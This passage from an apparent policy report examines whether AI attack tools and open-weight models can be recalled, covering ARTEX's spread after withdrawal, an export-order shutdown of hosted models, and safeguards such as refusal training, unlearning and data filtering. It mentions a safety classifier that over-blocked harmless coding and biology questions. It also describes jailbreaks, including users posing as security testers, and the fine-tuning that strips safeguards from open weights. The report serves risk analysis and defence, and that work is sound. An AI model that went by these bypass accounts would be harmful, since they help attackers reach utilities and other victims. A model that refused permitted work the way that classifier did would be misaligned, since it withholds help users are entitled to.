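Forks also make defence harder. ReversingLabs, a security company, examined 184 versions that operators had built from 11 forks, and found agents that replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so defenders won't find the program on the victim's machine. They do better looking for behaviour the forks share, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart.

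### What the console counts prove

Operators control ARTEX through a web page called a console. Every version, including the renamed and translated ones, displays the same icon in the browser tab. Researchers at the security company Intezer searched for that icon in records of internet scans from 1 June to 24 November. They found 8,427 consoles that anyone on the internet could reach, of which 7,596 (90.1%) first appeared after the removal.

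Thousands of people or organisations could still get ARTEX after it was removed. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened", but the figures don't show that the removal sped up its spread, or even that it made no difference.

Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, so there were probably no more than about 50 by the end of that month. By 8 October there were 831, so the total had doubled roughly every nine days. Between the removal and 24 November, the total grew about tenfold, doubling every two weeks. ARTEX's growth rate was therefore lower after the removal than before it. Growth usually slows as a tool becomes common, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that the removal worked. But any tool whose users double every two weeks will have gained about 90% of them in the last seven weeks, whether or not its author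 has withdrawn it.

Publicity grew at the same time. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the FBI published warnings about ARTEX in October and November, and more people learned from them that the tool existed and worked, including criminals and security staff who wanted to study it. Nobody can know how many consoles there would have been if Autumn-27 had left the code up and kept improving it.

The number of consoles is also a poor estimate of the number of attackers. Many belong to researchers and companies' testing teams. Intezer counted internet addresses, so it would count a console twice if its operator moved it to another server. One person can also run several consoles. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for about eight days or less, while 1,458 lasted at least 30 days. The count may also miss some attackers, because a console doesn't need to be reachable from the internet and careful attackers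 would hide theirs.

A separate count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, indicates how large these effects can be. In early November, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles. About 650 of them belonged to two groups of identically configured servers, leaving around 815 apparently separate installations. Censys stressed that not all of them were malicious, although TechRadar began its article by calling them "malicious instances".

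| Count | Period | Exposed consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Intezer, all consoles seen | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer, online in the last week of the data | Late November | About 4,200 |
| Censys | Early November | 1,465 hosts |
| Censys, without the two large groups | Early November | About 815 |
| Figure in the FBI alert | Early November | More than 1,600 |

The Censys and Intezer figures are compatible. Intezer's total covers almost six months and includes consoles that had already disappeared, while Censys reported only those it could detect around one date, and its scans may have missed some.

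Censys also looked for signs of misuse and found that 155 hosts, about 11% of the total, ran at least one other tool common in cyberattacks. That count could be higher or lower than the number of attackers, because legitimate testers use some of the same tools and an attacker may keep them on another server.

The language of the consoles is better evidence of what the withdrawal failed to stop. About 19% of those with a readable title were in English. The English translation came out on the day the author removed the original, so most of these consoles, possibly as many as 1,600, probably came from a version that other people published after the author had stopped. The 80% in Chinese could have come from forks or from copies downloaded before October.

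### CyberStrikeAI, withdrawn in November

A second withdrawal soon followed. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the open-source framework CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued it in November because attackers were abusing it. The company said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks by then and that independent copies remained available.

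ThreatBook had more resources than a lone developer, but it could only take down what it controlled. Attackers had ignored a notice in the project telling users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. Kaspersky linked the framework to intrusions at educational organisations in Africa and Latin America.

It is too early to say how the removal affected CyberStrikeAI's use. Users who lose either CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX can switch to the other. Censys had already found at least 70 servers running both.

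Withdrawal may still have a modest benefit, because once the official version is gone, anyone who downloads a copy, including a criminal, has to trust a stranger not to have hidden malware in it. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of forks that appear elsewhere. A skilled group can inspect the code, but a beginner may not know how.

### From code to model weights

ARTEX is a program, so its history is only indirect evidence about models. The closest parallel is in the copying. A developer who publishes weights in the ordinary way has no more control over copies on other people's machines than Autumn-27 or ThreatBook had over copies of ARTEX.

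Removing a leading model's weights from a platform could matter more than removing ARTEX's code, which is small enough for anyone to store and share. The weights can take up a terabyte or so, and few websites will host files that large for free. But a terabyte takes only about two and a quarter hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and one person with a copy can pass it on. Running such a model also takes expensive hardware, while ARTEX can run on an ordinary rented server because the heavy computing happens wherever the model is hosted.

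Code is easier to change than a model's weights. ARTEX had an English version within a day of being withdrawn, and programmers could rename it or add features without special equipment. Changing a model's behaviour usually takes fine-tuning, which costs more than editing code but far less than training a new model. An attacker doesn't need to change the weights if the original model already does what they want.

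The biggest difference is that attack software is easier to replace than a leading open-weight model. Four other frameworks in CISA's notice do much the same job as ARTEX, and a competent programmer could write another, while very few organisations can train a leading model. If a developer withdrew the strongest open-weight model before many people had copied it, attackers might have to use a weaker one for months. Early withdrawal is therefore more valuable for weights than for attack software, but the developer would have to notice the danger within hours or days. Autumn-27 acted the day after CrowdStrike's report, but that was ten weeks after the release.

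## A hosted model switched off and released weights that were withdrawn

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two hosted models for every customer within five hours of receiving a government order. Microsoft once withdrew a set of weights within hours of releasing them, but copies stayed online for years.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

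On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and risked civil and criminal penalties for violations. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents.

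Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not block only the people the order covered. The order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also came from customers' software rather than from a person typing. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that companies might have to check who was using each of these software connections.

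The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A post with the same title by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) records when his own access ended. His script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

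Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The word "recalling" is fair for a hosted model because no customer had a copy to keep.

Less than five hours is fast for a company responding to an unexpected legal order, but a shutdown at that speed would not stop every attack. The ConnectWise attackers sometimes needed less than three hours. Fable 5 had been available for three days before the order, and any attack tools people had made with it by then would still work.

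#### Whether the shutdown was worth it

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the method gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code.

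Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order did little about the specific danger that prompted it. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, and Moonshot released a version of Kimi K2.7 under a permissive licence in the week of the ban. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that an export control "can buy friction and time", but only over something kept in one place. The shutdown may still have helped keep attackers from using Mythos 5's stronger abilities, which Anthropic considered attractive to them.

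Defenders also lost access. On 26 June, after two weeks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including some that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

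The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding work more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions. They couldn't keep using the earlier version, which would have been possible with an open-weight model.

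Some lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questioned whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. American export rules also exempt some widely published software, an exception that could matter more for open weights. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Other agencies had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026), and the official responsible for export controls told Congress that they didn't need to. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, whereas a government can't count on an anonymous person with a copy of the weights to comply.

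### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion

In February 2023 Meta tried to give researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, without releasing them to everyone. Applicants had to agree to a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided each request individually, according to CyberScoop. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that about a week after Meta began accepting requests, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta could not stop the spread by having one server shut down.

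Meta could still act against copies on ordinary websites. In a copyright notice sent to GitHub on 20 March, Meta (2023) named one repository and stated that most or all of its forks infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. The ARTEX translation and its thousands of forks, by contrast, were still on GitHub in late November. A rights holder's complaint can evidently remove many copies from a cooperative platform at once. But the notice did not affect the torrents, which had already been spreading for more than two weeks when Meta sent it.

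Microsoft acted much sooner with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers released in April 2024. They deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet".

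OctoAI, a company that had just begun hosting WizardLM-2, described a surge of interest after the deletion from people who presumed that the model was toxic, and many of them made copies. OctoAI kept offering it and had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the model it was built on. So Microsoft seems to have withdrawn a fairly well-behaved model because it had missed a procedure. A dangerous model could have spread in the same way, and saying that it was withdrawn for safety reasons might have attracted more people to it.

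The third model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, had been public since 2022. Stanford University researchers found that its training data contained links to child sexual abuse images, and that it was the most popular model for generating explicit images. One of the researchers, David Thiel, called for models that could still produce abuse imagery to be withdrawn. On 29 August 2024, the developer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway, removed the model from its official Hugging Face page. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

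Campaigners had asked Runway and Hugging Face about the model shortly before its removal, so pressure probably influenced the timing, though Runway did not say so. Hugging Face denied removing the model. Users had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model-sharing site Civitai still offered it after the removal, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Another copy, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has the same hash (a digital fingerprint of a file) as Runway's original, so it is the same model.

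### Removals in 2025

The following year, on 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four voices. Eleven days later it removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It did not say what they had done. Users had already backed up the code, so its removal only made VibeVoice less convenient to use. Microsoft also disabled the online demonstration, but in 2026 its page still linked to the weights of a smaller version.

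A much larger removal began in May 2025, when Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Payment companies had pressed it to act because many users were making sexual images of people without their consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where uploaders had given them names such as "Test model" to hide their purpose.

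That is roughly a tenth of the deleted models, if Civitai deleted about 50,000. The rest may survive on private computers, but they would be harder to find. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that its journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models in their article, and that Hugging Face removed only some of the models.

None of these removals involved a leading language model that attackers had used against a utility. They are still useful evidence because copying a file works the same way whatever the model does. But a leading language model is much larger than Civitai's models, so fewer people could store or run it.

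### What platforms and licences can do

A platform can disable a model's page or require users to apply before they download. A developer can write a licence that lets it withdraw permission later. These measures work best on people who want to follow the rules or have something to lose.

Takedowns depend partly on the licence. Meta had given LLaMA only to approved researchers, so it could complain that everyone else was sharing it without permission. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache licence, which allows anyone to copy and share the model. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses that licence as an example of a permission that a developer can't retract. People who uploaded WizardLM-2 again after Microsoft deleted it were therefore within their rights.

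Platforms can also apply their own rules, whatever the licence allows. When Hugging Face blocks a model for breaking its content policy, visitors see the notice *Access to this model has been disabled*. Below one such notice, readers could still see the uploader's instruction to duplicate the model in case the page went down. Platforms can be cautious when rights are in dispute. The discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* records an earlier request to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Hugging Face only flagged the model while it waited for a formal legal request.

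Requiring an application gives the developer a list of people who received the weights, and it may discourage some misuse. But if one approved applicant leaks the weights, they become public, and people can get them without applying.

Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that would let developers ban particular uses of a model, or require users to install a newer version or stop using the model altogether. A developer would have to act in good faith, apply the change to all users and give them time to comply (30 days in their example). Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the change too.

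If WizardLM-2 had carried such a licence, Microsoft could have told OctoAI to stop offering it. OctoAI had customers and a reputation to protect, and Microsoft could have sued it. A criminal planning to hack a waterworks already risks prison and is unlikely to worry about breaking a licence. The developer may not know who that person is or where they live. A utility using the same model to check its own systems would probably comply, so ending the licence could take the model away from defenders while attackers kept it.

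Gagnon and colleagues concede that changing the licence alone probably wouldn't reach every copy, but they call it "defeatist" to accept that nothing can be done after release. They have a point, because hosting companies serve many people who couldn't run a large model themselves, and a revocable licence would give a developer a way to make those companies stop offering the model. This would do much more to limit ordinary access than to stop a determined attacker.

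Platforms can also remove many copies by acting against a few accounts. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had uploaded 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three, with 936 uploads, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But other accounts and sites also hold copies, and 10a Labs points out that acting against one original leaves the repackaged versions in circulation.

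### Why deleting nearly every copy is not enough

A simple calculation illustrates how hard a complete recall would be. Suppose that 1,000 people each hold one copy of a file, and that each deletes it with a probability of 0.99. If their decisions are independent, the probability that no copy remains is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would be left. For an even chance of deleting them all, each holder would have to delete with a probability of about 0.9993.

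The chance that no copy of a withdrawn model remains is about 90% with ten holders and about 37% with 100. This is the best argument for withdrawing a dangerous model quickly. But quick withdrawal may not be enough, because the few early holders of WizardLM-2 included people who shared their copies on purpose.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. If 900 of the copies are on one platform, the platform can delete them together, which makes complete deletion more likely than calculated. But people also react to deletions by making new copies, as they did with WizardLM-2 and the Civitai models, so the number of holders can grow during the recall.

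It is also unrealistic to assume that every holder is equally likely to delete the file. Criminals who plan to use it are the people the recall most needs to reach, but they might be almost certain to keep it, while a company with a legal department might be almost certain to delete it. If just one of the 1,000 holders never deletes the file, the chance of removing every copy is zero.

### What removal still achieves

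A recall that leaves ten copies out of 1,000 has failed to remove the model, but may have put the model out of reach of most people. Somebody who only wants to try a model for an evening may give up if the official page is gone and the remaining copies have meaningless names. Evidence from 10a Labs supports this indirectly. The researchers found that the number of new GitHub applications using models without safeguards grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

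The increase began before a new tool greatly raised the supply of these models. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people download and run a model with a single command. Developers therefore seem to respond more to how easily they can use a model than to how many models exist. This suggests that removing models from the services that are easiest to use could matter more than removing obscure copies. It doesn't prove that removing a model reduces attacks, since criminals may behave differently from application developers.

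Extra effort probably wouldn't stop a state-backed group, which could keep its own archive. It might stop some of the less skilled people the FBI worries about, but ARTEX spread after it was withdrawn, so the effect may be limited.

Withdrawn models also lose importance with age. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to hosting companies, tracks one such model in *WizardLM-2 8x22B*. It still ranked the model 240th in weekly use in May 2026, two years after Microsoft deleted it, but no company has offered it there since 18 November 2026. Hosting companies kept selling access for two and a half years after the deletion, so competition from newer models is a more likely reason for its disappearance from OpenRouter than anything Microsoft did. Comfy-Org likewise describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations out of date and says it keeps its copy partly for testing older software.

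An old model can still be dangerous to a utility, however, as the Toronto worm experiment showed. And if attackers stop using an old model because they can download a better one, the utility is no safer.

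## Safeguards built into weights before release

Since nobody can reliably recall copies of an open-weight model, a developer who wants to limit its use has to build in the limits before publishing the file. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this works much better for biology than for hacking. A lock that could switch off copies would need secure chips, and nobody has demonstrated such a lock on a leading model.

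### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests. This changes the model's behaviour far more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals at low cost. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its own gpt-oss-120b as a test. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its abilities. People can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.

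Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a benchmark for tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives when someone who holds the weights tries to remove it. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, which excluded models that agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to help a saboteur. Every model still scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones were about as easy to alter.

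Refusals can still deter a casual user who runs a model without modifying it. But 10a Labs found thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers had already removed the safeguards, so the same user can download one of those instead.

Refusals are also a weak barrier to hacking, because a criminal's request can look exactly like a security tester's. The attackers in Taiwan reportedly got past refusals by claiming to be testers. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused.

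### Removing knowledge after training

In unlearning, developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it could not help even if it did not refuse. In one method, called circuit breaking, they train the model so that its internal signals become scrambled on dangerous topics but remain normal on others.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on questions about weapons-related biology, and at first it worked well. They then trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, and the protection quickly disappeared. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, since the new text could not have supplied it. Tse and colleagues likewise write that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known unlearning methods,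 none of which could stop a model from relearning hazardous biology.

Inventors of these defences often report much better results than outsiders do. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often claim that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights). A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore put little trust in a defence that only its inventors have tested.

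### Training against simulated tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented TAR, a method designed to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. It repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack would fail. They reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the demanding attacks they tried, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

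Other researchers overturned that result within months by changing details of the attack, such as the training data or the random seed. Hossain and colleagues later found that TAR lowered one model's worst score for harmful help from 0.88 to about 0.76. The same model's score on general knowledge fell from about 45% to 18%, partly because it no longer gave answers in the requested format. Few developers would accept that loss for such a small reduction in harmful help.

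*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such defences fail. It surveys fifteen of them and finds that each prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who trains it only briefly. Some are meant to make harmful training ineffective, and others to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker is left with a harmful but useless model.

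Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models, then trained the models on harmful examples at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions scored within 0.013 of the undefended one after this training.

Even a tiny increase counts towards the 72 out of 72, so the figure makes the defences look weaker than they were. One defence kept one of the models fairly harmless throughout, and some runs produced a harmful model only by damaging its general abilities, which is a partial success for the defender. But the researchers used the same simple attack every time, whereas a real attacker could tailor it to the defence. A developer also has to settle on a defence before release, and an attacker can then study the published weights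 and decide how long to train.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

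The filter first searched for terms related to dangerous biology. The strict version removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8% to 10% of the total. For the last phase of training, a milder version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

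The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not give the models the missing knowledge.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and anyone who can do that can probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding good training material would be harder. The research dataset they used, together with its tests and companion datasets, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. This difficulty might stop a small group, but it is less likely to stop a state with its own experts.

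Later work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models were about as weak in medicine as if they had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. However, those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

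Developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). But partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

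*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model learns the material, but training confines it to designated weights that the developer can delete before release. In principle, a developer could publish the reduced version and give the complete one to trusted users, such as a company that tests utilities' security. Tse and colleagues note that this kind of separation has so far worked only at small scale.

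### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked for biology but has not reliably prevented toxic language, which reflects a model's tendencies more than its knowledge of facts.

Hacking skill is much harder to separate out, because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the same code. A filter that removed everything useful to attackers would also remove much of what programmers, including those who protect utilities, want from a model. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

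A model can become better at hacking than its developer expected. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", that these abilities had developed faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

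Users can also supply missing information while the model is running. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tried stopped an attack that combined supplied documents with fine-tuning.

This weakness may matter less for biology than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. But an AI agent breaking into a network can act on what it reads, within minutes and at many sites. The Toronto worm did this with flaws that became public after its model was trained.

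Knowledge of industrial control systems might be easier to filter out of training data than general hacking knowledge, since fewer documents describe these systems' unusual protocols and devices. But an attacker could give the model the manuals, many of which are public. Filtering could also make the model less useful to utility engineers, who would want it to understand their equipment.

### Testing the worst case before release

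A developer can't count on safeguards staying in place, so it needs to know what the model could do after someone removes them and trains it further. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

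OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as good at hacking as they could by training it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They also gave it a web browser and the tools that security testers use.

The extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below that of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. In tests on five small simulated networks, neither model could complete any of them without hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of cyber risk, even after this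 training.

Removing the model's refusals did not improve its results in these tests because it had not refused the tasks to begin with. Most of its failures came from general problems: it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. More hacking practice did not fix these problems, but developers try to fix them in every new model because they also hurt ordinary work. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network once.

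OpenAI's result was therefore good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025 but weak evidence about its successors. The researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss because they used fairly simple supporting software. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk even if each adds only a little.

Few other developers have published such a test. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025 and found one only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend a lower limit on dangerous abilities than for a hosted model, because the developer can't add controls after release.

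Z.ai, which helped write that framework, had already tried a cautious release with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned, and it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime. Z.ai released the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August.

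*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that hosted models are safer, but its result is consistent with what Hossain and colleagues found for open-weight models generally. The result is more worrying than a similar one for gpt-oss would have been, because GLM-5.3 can build complete working attacks by itself.

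A delay before release can help even if the safeguards fail, because defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software over several months. A two-week delay is much less useful to a utility, which may need that long just to schedule an outage and install one fix.

### What a real off switch would need

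An off switch would have to work on copies that the developer can't reach. In principle, a developer could publish weights that expire on a certain date, need a key from its server, or run only on approved chips.

Weights are a list of numbers that a separate program loads and uses to do the calculations. Any check on the date or on permission to run the model has to be in that program. Whoever controls the machine can delete the check or load the weights with a different program.

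Encrypted weights are useless without the key. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and the owner of an ordinary machine can copy the decrypted weights. That copy needs no key and can be shared with anyone, so one uncooperative holder is enough to defeat the encryption, just as one is enough to defeat a recall of the weights.

Some researchers try to build a lock into the weights, so that the model works properly only when the user supplies a set of secret values. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that in earlier versions of this idea, adapting the model to a new subject often breaks the lock and restores full access. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), the developer protects a small, safety-critical part of the model and leaves users free to train the rest. The study doesn't consider attackers who delete or replace the protected part, because doing so would cost much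 more than ordinary fine-tuning. A well-funded group might still do it, though, and publish the result.

#### What secure hardware would change

Secure hardware would take some control away from the machine's owner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes hardware enclaves, which are protected areas with encryption keys built into the chip. The hardware encrypts data before it leaves the processor and blocks other programs from accessing the enclave's contents. An enclave can also prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and is running the expected program.

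A developer could send a key only to chips that pass the check, and make each key last for, say, a month. If attackers misused the model, the developer could stop renewing the keys, and the copies would stop working within weeks. To keep using the model, an attacker would have to break the chip's protection, which should be far harder than editing a program. But a single success would again release the weights to everyone, and an intrusion that takes hours could be over well before a key expired.

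*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that AI chips encrypt weights during training, so that only authorised chips could run the finished model. Such a system would need suitable chips nearly everywhere, and governments would have to require them for large or risky training projects. Their ability to do so depends on who controls the supply of chips. The system would not affect weights that are already public, including those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

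Another possibility is to build the weights permanently into a chip, the most extreme of three kinds of hardware protection that *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes. This would make the weights very hard to copy, but it wouldn't provide an off switch, since the buyer could keep using the chip.

Cryptography could in theory let a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, so nobody would have to trust the chip. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

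A developer could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own server, which it could switch off at any time. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down. In experiments with small models, attackers have easily reconstructed small missing parts, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this would be for a large one.

#### Why such a model would hardly be open

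An off switch would let a developer revoke access to a model or discontinue it, two powers that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists as lost once people download the model. Users could still keep their data on their own machines, but they would need the developer's continuing permission to run the model. For this reason, Casper and colleagues do not count locked or divided models as open-weight releases in the traditional sense. They see such models as possible intermediate stages, in which a developer can watch for problems before deciding whether to publish everything.

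A waterworks that ran a locked model on an isolated network would have to connect the network to the key server from time to time, or lose the model when the key expired. A government could order the developer to stop issuing keys, and a locked model on a utility's own computers would then stop working, much as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did for their users in June 2026.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint lets someone recognise a model after others have renamed or altered it. It can be a pattern in the weights or an unusual reply that the developer trained the model to give to a particular prompt.

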